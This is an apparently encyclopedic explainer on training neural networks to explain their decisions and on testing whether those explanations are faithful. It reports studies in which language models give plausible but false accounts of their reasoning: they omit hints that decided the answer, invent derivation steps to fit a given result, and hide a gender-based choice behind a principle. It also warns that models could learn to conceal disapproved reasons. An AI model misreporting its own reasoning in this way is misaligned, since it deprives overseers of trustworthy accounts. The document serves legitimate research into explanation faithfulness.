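# Training neural networks to explain their own decisions, and the limits of such explanations for systems more capable than humans

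## What a self-explanation is and how its accuracy is tested

A self-explanation is a neural network's own account of why it produced a particular output. A network that rejects a loan application might mark the applicant's income and unpaid debts as its reasons. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can write its reasons in sentences. Doctors, regulators and engineers would like to rely on such accounts because a large network's inner workings are nearly unreadable. Developers can train networks to produce them, but the accounts are often wrong about the decisions they describe. A longer-term worry, raised by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in 2019, is that an explanation of a very complex system must either simplify or be too large for anyone to understand.

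A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The first list describes a case, and each item of the case, such as an applicant's income or a word in a question, is an input feature. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (for instance, turning negative results into zero) and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer holds while the network processes an input are its activations, which change with each input while the weights stay the same.

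Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A language model is first trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning then further adjusts the same weights, using a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions or explaining answers.

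An engineer could print all of a large model's billions of weights, and every activation behind a rejected loan, and still not know what reason to give the applicant. Asking the model for its reasons is far easier, but ordinary training gives little assurance that the reply describes the computation. Models learn what explanations look like from text in which people explain themselves. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out that imitating human explanations may reveal little about a model if it solves the task differently from people.

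### Faithful, plausible and comprehensible

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually drove the decision. It is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. It is comprehensible if its intended reader can follow and use it. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the engineer's printout leaves nothing out, but no applicant could use it.

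The more dangerous combination is an explanation that sounds right but is false. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This is a respectable ethical position and easy to understand. But when the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, which the principle would not allow. Its choice depended on the victims' gender, which its explanation had not mentioned.

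According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful explanation should identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they worked together. It need not report every multiplication. Even this standard is hard to check directly, since the true causes lie somewhere in the activations, so researchers mostly experiment from outside. They build a counterfactual, a version of the input with one thing changed, such as the dilemma with swapped genders, and run the model on it to see whether the output changes. The three tests below turn such reruns into a score in different ways.

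### The hint test

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, tends to improve the answer, and people commonly read it as an explanation of the answer too. The hint test plants a known cause in the question and then looks for that cause in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Put the question to the model without any hint and record the answer.
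2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, picked at random.
3. Keep the case only if the model moves from its first answer to the hinted option. The hint is the only thing that changed, so it made the difference.
4. Have a judge, in practice another language model, read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Young used six kinds of hint. Three were a statement that a Stanford professor favored the target option, a claim that the model had picked that option in an earlier conversation, and an answer key placed in tags around the question. The other three were a note about what the automatic grader expected, an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorized access, and an unannounced reordering that always put the target option first.

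The test keeps only the cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that always cited the hint as its reason would score 100%. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which a good chain of thought cites a hint if and only if the hint changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that the test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a network, and the hint may be among the things left out. On questions that take several steps of reasoning, many of the chains of thought that the hint test had marked as unfaithful were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models.

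This is a fair defense of a text that gives real reasons but omits one. It works less well for a case that Barez and colleagues retell from research on a model's internals. The prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that ended in 4, but its activations showed that it had made up the steps to fit, working backward from the 4 to pick an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead there.

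### Simulatability

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls settings with planted hints narrow because each hint is one known input feature with one expected effect. Simulatability is a broader measure. It is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's outputs on changed inputs.

In one example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short function that returns a random number and has two settings named "max" and "min". Gemma reported that the function returned values from 2 to 9, but the actual range was 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names misled the model because they suggest the ends of a range. If so, neutral names should remove the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, and in 1 of 30 when the settings were renamed "a" and "b".

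Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a score for self-explanations. They took cases from public datasets, for example a description of a patient, and asked a model for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Next they picked other cases from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. A second language model, the predictor, saw the original case, the first model's answer and the new case, and guessed how the first model would answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the first model answered the new case, which showed whether each guess was correct.

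The prediction without the explanation is essential, because a predictor can often guess well from general knowledge. The score counts only the improvement, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% of the time with it. The explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

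Changed inputs test an explanation better when they are close to the original, because the answers to more distant ones can depend on things the explanation doesn't cover. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. A predictor who has read it must then guess whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation never mentioned.

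Most studies use language models as predictors because they are cheap, though *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports a trial with human readers. In both cases, the test measures what an explanation reveals about behavior, not whether it describes the computation that produces the behavior.

### The phi score

Siegel and colleagues designed the phi score for a test in which they insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and run the model again. They then record whether the word changed the answer and whether the new explanation mentions the word.

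In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a scene and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. One scene had a teacher telling students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement was that the teacher wanted the class to enjoy a field trip. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered "neither". When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the answer changed to "contradicts", and the explanation mentioned the exultant enjoyment. Another scene had an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. Calling the building "greyish" changed the answer on whether the man was outdoors. The explanation was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which sounds more sensible than the real reason for the change, an irrelevant adjective that the explanation left out.

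The results of many insertions can be put in a table with four cells, according to whether the inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanation mentions 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
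| Word did not change the answer | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The phi score is the correlation between the two yes-or-no facts. To compute it, multiply the two cells where mention and influence agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\varphi = \frac{16 \times 72 - 8 \times 4}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 24 \times 76}} = \frac{1120}{1708} \approx 0.66$$

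A perfect explainer, which mentions exactly the 20 influential words, scores 1.

An older test counted only the top row and would give this model 16 out of 20, or 80%. A model could raise that to 100% by copying the whole question into every explanation. The phi score removes this incentive. If the model mentions all 100 words, both cells in the "omits" column are zero, and so is the top of the fraction. The mentions then carry no information about which words mattered, so researchers count the score as zero. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that mentioning nothing has the same effect. Mentioning words at random also scores zero on average because, for example, mentioning half of the 20 words that mattered and half of the 80 that didn't gives 10 × 40 − 40 × 10 = 0.

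One weakness of the phi score is that it depends on how often the inserted words change the model's answer. On one of the datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions did. On such a dataset, the explainer from the table, still mentioning 80% of influential words and 10% of the rest, would score about 0.26 instead of 0.66, because its false mentions would far outnumber the true ones. Phi scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. A high score also doesn't guarantee faithful explanations in the cases people worry about most. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model under pressure to score well could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

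### How often models leave out the deciding hint

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with an experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option was in the same position in every worked example in the prompt. The models learned the pattern and often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the position in their chains of thought and gave detailed arguments for whichever option they had chosen.

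Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They introduced the six kinds of hint that Young later adapted. When a hint had decided the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. As Young recounts, the unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Chen and colleagues also found that when models learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for scoring well, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

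Both sets of figures describe models that newer ones have since replaced, and some of the newer ones do better. In March 2026 Young reported results for 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, several of them only months old. Across 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged an answer from unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, but a supposed earlier answer of their own 35.5% of the time.

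The 25% and 70% figures, a year apart, aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The provider may also have updated the model in the meantime. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable than any single percentage.

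The explanation a user sees may be worse than the chain of thought. Reasoning models usually keep the chain of thought separate from the final answer, and many products show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the answer did not; the reverse happened in 0.5%. The paper identified mentions by keyword, so some may not admit that the hint had any influence. Still, someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of all cases.

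Smaller models without special reasoning training still often fail to acknowledge hints that influenced them. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, September 2026) used a detector trained on activations to tell when a hint had influenced a model. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the hint in only 28.6% of those cases, and Gemma 2 9B in only 23.1%. Both models are from 2024.

The best evidence on the leading closed models of early 2026 comes from simulatability tests, and it is more encouraging. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, reducing their errors by between 11% and 37%. The explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide, though most of the errors remained even with the best ones. In roughly 7% of cases for the strongest models, and up to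 15% for the smallest, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong guess.

Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that relied on the chain of thought being a true record of the model's reasoning.

Increasing a model's size looks like an unreliable way to make its explanations more faithful. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models and found that the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure. But their tasks were common-sense questions, where a good model's real reasons are usually acceptable and there is no disadvantage to stating them. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and its score on the hint test. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, steadily in Qwen 3 and less consistently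 in Gemma 3, but found no clear trend among closed models. Several groups have started to train models directly to do better on tests of this kind.

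## Networks built to give a reason with each decision

Between 2016 and 2020, before it was common to ask a chatbot for its reasons, researchers designed networks that output a reason with every decision. Most of these networks were small and did a single job, such as rating a beer review or grading an x-ray. In some designs the network computes its decision from the reason, which should make the reason faithful. In others the network learns to give the kind of reason a person would give.

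### Choosing the words first

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) split a network for beer reviews into two parts. A selector reads the whole review and chooses which words to keep. A predictor receives only those words and estimates how many stars the reviewer gave an aspect of the beer, such as its look. If the look got five stars, the selector should keep a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which serves as the explanation.

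Nobody told the selector which words to keep. The training data contained only reviews and their ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and training reduced this cost:

$$\text{cost} = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating, $y$ is the true one, and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The first term is the error in the rating. The second adds a penalty for each kept word, and the third adds a penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping, which favors keeping whole phrases.

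With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$, which are in the range that Lei and colleagues used, keeping a ten-word phrase from the middle of a review adds 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042 to the loss. Keeping the same ten words scattered singly through the review takes 20 switches and adds 0.015. A rating that is half a star off adds 0.01, so the phrase is worth keeping if it prevents an error of that size. Because keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice, training can't adjust it gradually, so it samples selections at random and makes those with lower loss more likely.

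The selections looked sensible when compared with about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence. Of the words the selector kept to explain the look rating, 96% came from sentences about the look. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. The selector kept only 7% to 14% of the text. To get these results, Lei and colleagues first had to pick out reviews whose ratings diverged, because a beer's ratings usually rise and fall together, which could make it hard for the model to learn which words belong to which rating.

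The selected words may not explain the decision, even though the predictor receives no others. Many researchers took that restriction as enough to call the selection faithful, but the selector processes the whole review and may already have determined the label, which it can pass on through its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a simple way to do this when the label is just positive or negative. The selector keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one, and the predictor learns to infer the label from the word's position, whatever the word is. Training doesn't discourage this code, because the predictions are correct and the penalty for selecting one word is tiny, so the reader is given a single word as the explanation, perhaps "the".

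Something close to this happened in practice. One reviewer wrote that a beer "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", and a version of the network gave a period, "looks", "no" and "no" as the reason for its negative prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the dropped words, while the selector is trained to make that prediction fail. If the dropped words include ones that reveal the label, the third network succeeds and the selector's loss increases. With this addition, the selector kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

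In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested how much the pattern of selection reveals about the network's decision. They had a new classifier predict the decision from only the positions of the kept and dropped words. On movie reviews, it was right 69% of the time with the design of Lei and colleagues, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a later version that trains the two parts separately, it was right 54% of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results show the information was available to the predictor, without proving that the predictor used it.

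The selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a review of an "interesting movie about the history of Iran" whose writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". A selector could reach a negative verdict from the word "Iran" and pass on only the word "disappointed". The predictor would then reach the same verdict from a word that seems to justify it, and the explanation would hide the selector's real reason. They proposed predicting from the full text first, then selecting words, then checking that those words alone lead to the same prediction. A reader can then take the words as evidence for the decision without assuming that they caused it.

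Researchers who test language models today still want to know which words affected a decision, but they have mostly stopped splitting the model into two parts. Instead, they change a word and run the whole model again, as Siegel and colleagues did by inserting adjectives.

### A sum that the reader can check

Even a truthful selection shows only which words a network used, not how it used them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, addressed this by making the network's last step a simple sum:

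$$f(x) = \theta_1(x)\,h_1(x) + \theta_2(x)\,h_2(x) + \dots + \theta_k(x)\,h_k(x)$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is a score for how strongly a concept is present in the input $x$. The concepts can be input features or patterns that the network learns, such as diagonal strokes in handwritten digits. Each $\theta_i(x)$ is a weight that a second network computes separately for each input. When the concepts are input features, each product $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$ is an attribution, a measure of how much that feature contributed to the output.

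Suppose a network of this kind approves a loan if the weighted sum is above zero. An applicant has an income of 0.8 and debts of 0.6, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are 2 and −3. The sum is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so the network rejects the application, and the explanation is that the debts outweighed the income.

But other weights give the same result. With −0.25 on income and 0 on debt, the sum is also −0.2. A network could do this for every applicant by setting the income weight to 2 − 3 × debt/income and the debt weight to 0. It would make the same decisions as the first network, but its explanations would never mention debt.

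Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a stability penalty to the training cost. When the concepts are the input features, it is

$$\text{penalty} = \lVert \nabla f(x) - \theta(x) \rVert$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Both loan networks compute 2 × income − 3 × debt, so for both of them this list is (2, −3). The first network's weights match it and the penalty is 0. The second network's weights are (−0.25, 0), which are off by 2.25 and 3, and the penalty is $\sqrt{2.25^2 + 3^2} = 3.75$. For learned concepts, the formula also takes into account how the concept scores respond to the input.

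Accuracy in recognizing handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 99.1% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. But a low penalty value only guarantees that the weights describe the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose the loan network also receives the applicant's district, as a 0 or a 1, and the weight on debt is −3 in district 0 and −1 in district 1. The same applicant scores −0.2 in district 0 and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 in district 1. If small changes to the district code around 0 or 1 don't affect the output, the penalty is zero at both, and the district's own weight can be zero too. The explanation given to the rejected applicant then mentions only income and debt, even though living in the other district would have changed the decision.

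Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola checked their weights by setting them to zero and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. This test shows that a term contributes to the sum, but not why its weight had that value.

Learned concepts are another weak point, because the stability penalty constrains the weights but not the network that produces the concepts. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered the pixels of a handwritten 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9 but gave it concept scores close to those of a 2, while the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concept scores were often closer to those of a different digit than the scores of two ordinary images of the same digit are to each other.

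It is also unclear what a learned concept means. People guess from the few training images that score highest on it, and the guess may not match anything an expert would recognize.

### Concepts that people name in advance

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) fixed the list of concepts before training. In their main medical example, the first part of the network scores a knee x-ray on ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part grades the arthritis from those ten scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct the score, and the grade changes accordingly.

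Koh and colleagues also measured how well radiologists' findings could be recovered from the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The average error was 0.676, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary network and about 0.53 for bottleneck networks. The concepts a network learns without labels may differ from the ones an expert uses.

They tried three ways of training the two parts, on the x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing color:

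| Training | How the second part learns | Error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | From the scores of the finished first part | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Together with the first part | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | Without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck network did no worse than the ordinary network. On birds, joint training closed most of the gap between them, because it let the first part adjust the concept scores in whatever way helped identify the species. Such adjustments can make a score carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) found that the concept scores did not respond to anything meaningful in the images.

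Leakage occurs even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a second part to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true answer to both concepts was always no. The second part should therefore have done no better than guessing, at 50%, but it reached 69%.

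The information came through because a concept score is a probability rather than a yes or no. An image that looks a little like a four might score 0.02, and one that looks less like a four might score 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the difference between them depends on the shape of the digit, and the second part learned to use it.

In another of their tests, networks had to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, with concepts for only two of the numbers. An ordinary network given the true labels of those two concepts scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number. So a doctor who reads that a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease rests on a high tremor score can't be sure that the network based the diagnosis on tremor.

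One remedy is to train the first part separately and round its scores to yes or no. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), this rules out leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident, because they found that even yes-or-no answers to a modest number of random, meaningless concepts revealed more about an image than expected. Rounding also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

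Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that incomplete concept lists are the normal case. A network that classifies animals without a concept for scales will have trouble recognizing reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. On this view, some leakage is benign if predictions still improve when an expert corrects the concepts. This is a good defense of such networks as tools but a weaker defense of their explanations, since a reader of the concept scores still doesn't learn what else contributed to a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that point but replies that with an incomplete list, a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

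Of the designs from this period, the concept bottleneck has the most visible following in 2026. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the self-explaining networks of 2018 as concept-based models too, but treats the bottleneck as the general form for most of the field. Newer versions no longer need people to label the concepts in every training example. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) credits this to models trained to match images with text, which can use a concept's name to score how well the concept fits a picture.

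Researchers now routinely measure leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November, compares how much a network's score for a concept reveals about the final answer with how much the true concept label reveals, and counts the excess as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), from the same month, retrains networks after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the images they are attached to. A network that still does well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a bottleneck built without concept labels leaked strongly.

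### Learning reasons from people

In the remaining designs, a network learns from sentences or reasons that people supply. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a network that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes." They called such a sentence a justification, meaning an account of how the visible evidence fits the answer, and distinguished it from introspection, which would explain how the network arrived at the answer.

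Hendricks and colleagues trained their network on sentences that people had written to describe birds, without saying why a bird belonged to its species. To get sentences that sounded like reasons, they rewarded the network when a separate classifier could guess the species from the sentence alone.

The sentence writer also received the species the network had already chosen. Hendricks and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the species could settle whether an unclear image showed a red eye or a red eyebrow. But the sentence may then mention a red eye because grebes have red eyes, not because the network detected one in the image.

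*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gave researchers a large collection of written explanations. It used about 570,000 pairs of sentences from the task in the museum example, which is to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Annotators saw each pair with its correct label and wrote an explanation. One pair described an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed, and the annotator explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

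This procedure produces a reason why the label is right, but it can't produce the network's reason for choosing that label, because the annotator has never seen the network. The difference matters on this dataset because networks can often find the label by a shortcut. Camburu and colleagues recount that an earlier network was given only the second sentence of each pair and still got 67% of the labels right. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Suppose the first sentence says a man is eating, the second says he is sleeping, and a network answers "contradiction" only because of the word "sleeping". The annotator has written that one can't eat and sleep at the same time, and training rewards the network for giving the same explanation, which is true and plausible but unrelated to how the network got its answer.

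Some evidence suggests that shortcuts work less well for explanations than for labels. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, only about 7 of 100 were correct, while a similar network got 66 of the same 100 labels right. So a network that explains well has probably used both sentences, but it may still have chosen the label some other way.

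Their first full network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 84%, the same as without explanations, but only about 35% of the explanations were correct when the label was right. A second version wrote the explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 64%, and accuracy fell to just under 82%.

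The second version is a text bottleneck, and like the other bottlenecks it can leak information about the label. Annotators tended to write "X implies Y" when the second sentence followed from the first and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" when it contradicted the first. The form of the explanation reveals the label whatever X and Y are, and the second network recovered the label from annotators' explanations about 97% of the time.

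When today's language models write a chain of thought, they still give the explanation before the answer. But the bottleneck is gone, because the model can read the question as well as the explanation while it writes the answer.

*TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), by Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), simplified imitation further by training a network to pick a reason from a fixed list. The method is based on how a supervisor trains a new loan officer. Each training example contains a case, a decision such as "reject", and a reason such as "insufficient salary". The method combines the decision and reason into one label, "reject because of insufficient salary", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict it. It then splits the predicted label back into a decision and a reason.

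In tic-tac-toe, where the reasons were to win, to block, to threaten or to take an empty square, the network gave the expected reason in 96.3% of test positions. Adding reasons to the training data also raised its accuracy in choosing moves from 96.5% to 97.4%. On about 10,000 home loan applications, 99.4% of the reasons were correct. That figure overstates how well the method works, because a short set of rules had generated the reasons and Hind and colleagues had changed the outcomes that didn't fit the rules. Codella, Hind and colleagues later applied the approach to chemical odors and skin cancer in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019).

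TED's reasons are comprehensible because experts supply them in terms their readers use. An auditor can also see every possible reason in advance. But a reason counts as "correct" if it is the one the experts would have given, and Hind and colleagues say that their method doesn't look into the model's own reasoning.

### Contradictory explanations

If a network's explanations expressed a settled understanding, they should at least agree with one another. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested this on the e-SNLI network that explains before it answers:

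1. Take an explanation that the network has given, and turn it into one that contradicts it. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Have a second network, trained to work backward, write a new second sentence that might lead to the contradictory explanation.
3. Run the original network on the new pair.
4. Count a success if it produces one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

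Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct. A manual check of 100 of these suggested that 82% involved realistic sentences, or about 443 of the 540. In one case, the network was given a description of a man snowboarding in midair. It answered that the statement that he was outside in the snow followed from the description, and gave the reason "Snowboarding is done outside." For the shorter statement that he was outside, it answered "contradiction" and gave the reason "Snowboarding is not done outside."

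The count is probably too low because it leaves out contradictions that are worded slightly differently. But the researchers found none in three manual searches of explanations, so an ordinary user might seldom notice one.

A contradiction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a network that detects a dog in a picture when asked about animals but misses it when asked about huskies. Its explanations, that there is a dog and that there is no dog, would contradict each other but both be faithful, because the fault would lie in the network's decisions. Telling whether a contradiction comes from the decisions or the explanations takes further investigation, which the 2019 study didn't attempt.

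Some training methods from 2026, including Hase and Potts's, still teach a model to explain itself. They train it on what it does when someone changes its input, whereas earlier methods used a person's explanation of the right answer.

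## Training language models on what would have changed their answers

Most methods that train a model on its own behavior follow the same recipe:

1. Run the model on an input and save its answer.
2. Run it on a counterfactual, such as the same input without a hint, and record whether the answer changed.
3. Have the model explain its first answer.
4. Adjust the weights so that explanations that agree with the record become more likely.

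No person has to judge which explanation sounds right. But a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's, so researchers usually collect a new record of these effects for each model they train. Like simulatability, the record covers only the model's behavior, not the computation behind it.

### Naming one influential word

The simplest explanation is a single word. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two Tulu 2 models, which are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, to name the word that mattered most when they classified a text. One task was to decide whether a short message was positive or negative. To find the right word, the researchers blacked out each word in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. The attribution of a word $w$ in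 a text $x$ is

$$a(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's original answer, $p$ is the probability the model gives to that answer, and $x_{-w}$ is the text with the word blacked out.

Suppose the model is 95% confident that the message "I hate waking up early" is negative. If its confidence drops to 40% without "hate" and to 93% without "early", the attributions are 0.55 and 0.02, and the model learns to give "hate" as its explanation.

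Doi and colleagues trained each model on about 50,000 such examples. They tested it by asking it to explain its answers to new messages, blacking out the word it named, and checking whether its answer changed. The larger model, with 13 billion weights, changed its answer 14% of the time before training and 26% after.

That result is better than it looks because most messages don't depend on any single word. The word with the highest attribution changed the answer in only about 30% of the training messages. With just two possible answers, no other single word could do better, so training closed most of the gap to that maximum.

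The models also learned two other styles of explanation. In one, the model copies the message with the key word blacked out. In the other, it changes a word, for example from "hate" to "love", so that its own answer would flip. Training raised the score in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three styles. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, rarely helped.

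Some of the improvement carried over from one style to another. A model trained only to name words in messages also got better at blacking them out and at rewriting the message. Less of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After training on messages, the larger model's score for naming words rose by 7 percentage points on pairs of sentences and by 4 on news headlines, while the other two styles mostly failed to transfer. The model's successful explanations were often words like "not" and "hate" for messages and words like "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines, so it wasn't reciting a fixed list of emotional words.

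### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

An explanation in full sentences has no single correct wording, so a model has no obvious text to imitate. Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, so that the model learned from explanations it had written itself.

They worked with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and two kinds of insertion. One was a random adjective or adverb, as in the test behind the phi score. The other was an opinion that favored a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The phi score is a correlation over a whole dataset, so it can't grade a single explanation. Each explanation therefore earned a simpler reward:

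$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer} \\ 1 & \text{if it omits the insertion and the insertion did not change the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half of the possible reward. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question, and training raised the probability of those that earned more than the group's average.

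The table shows phi scores before and after training. The "familiar" tasks are the two used in training, with new questions, and the "held-out" tasks are two others.

| Insertion | Model | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
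| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

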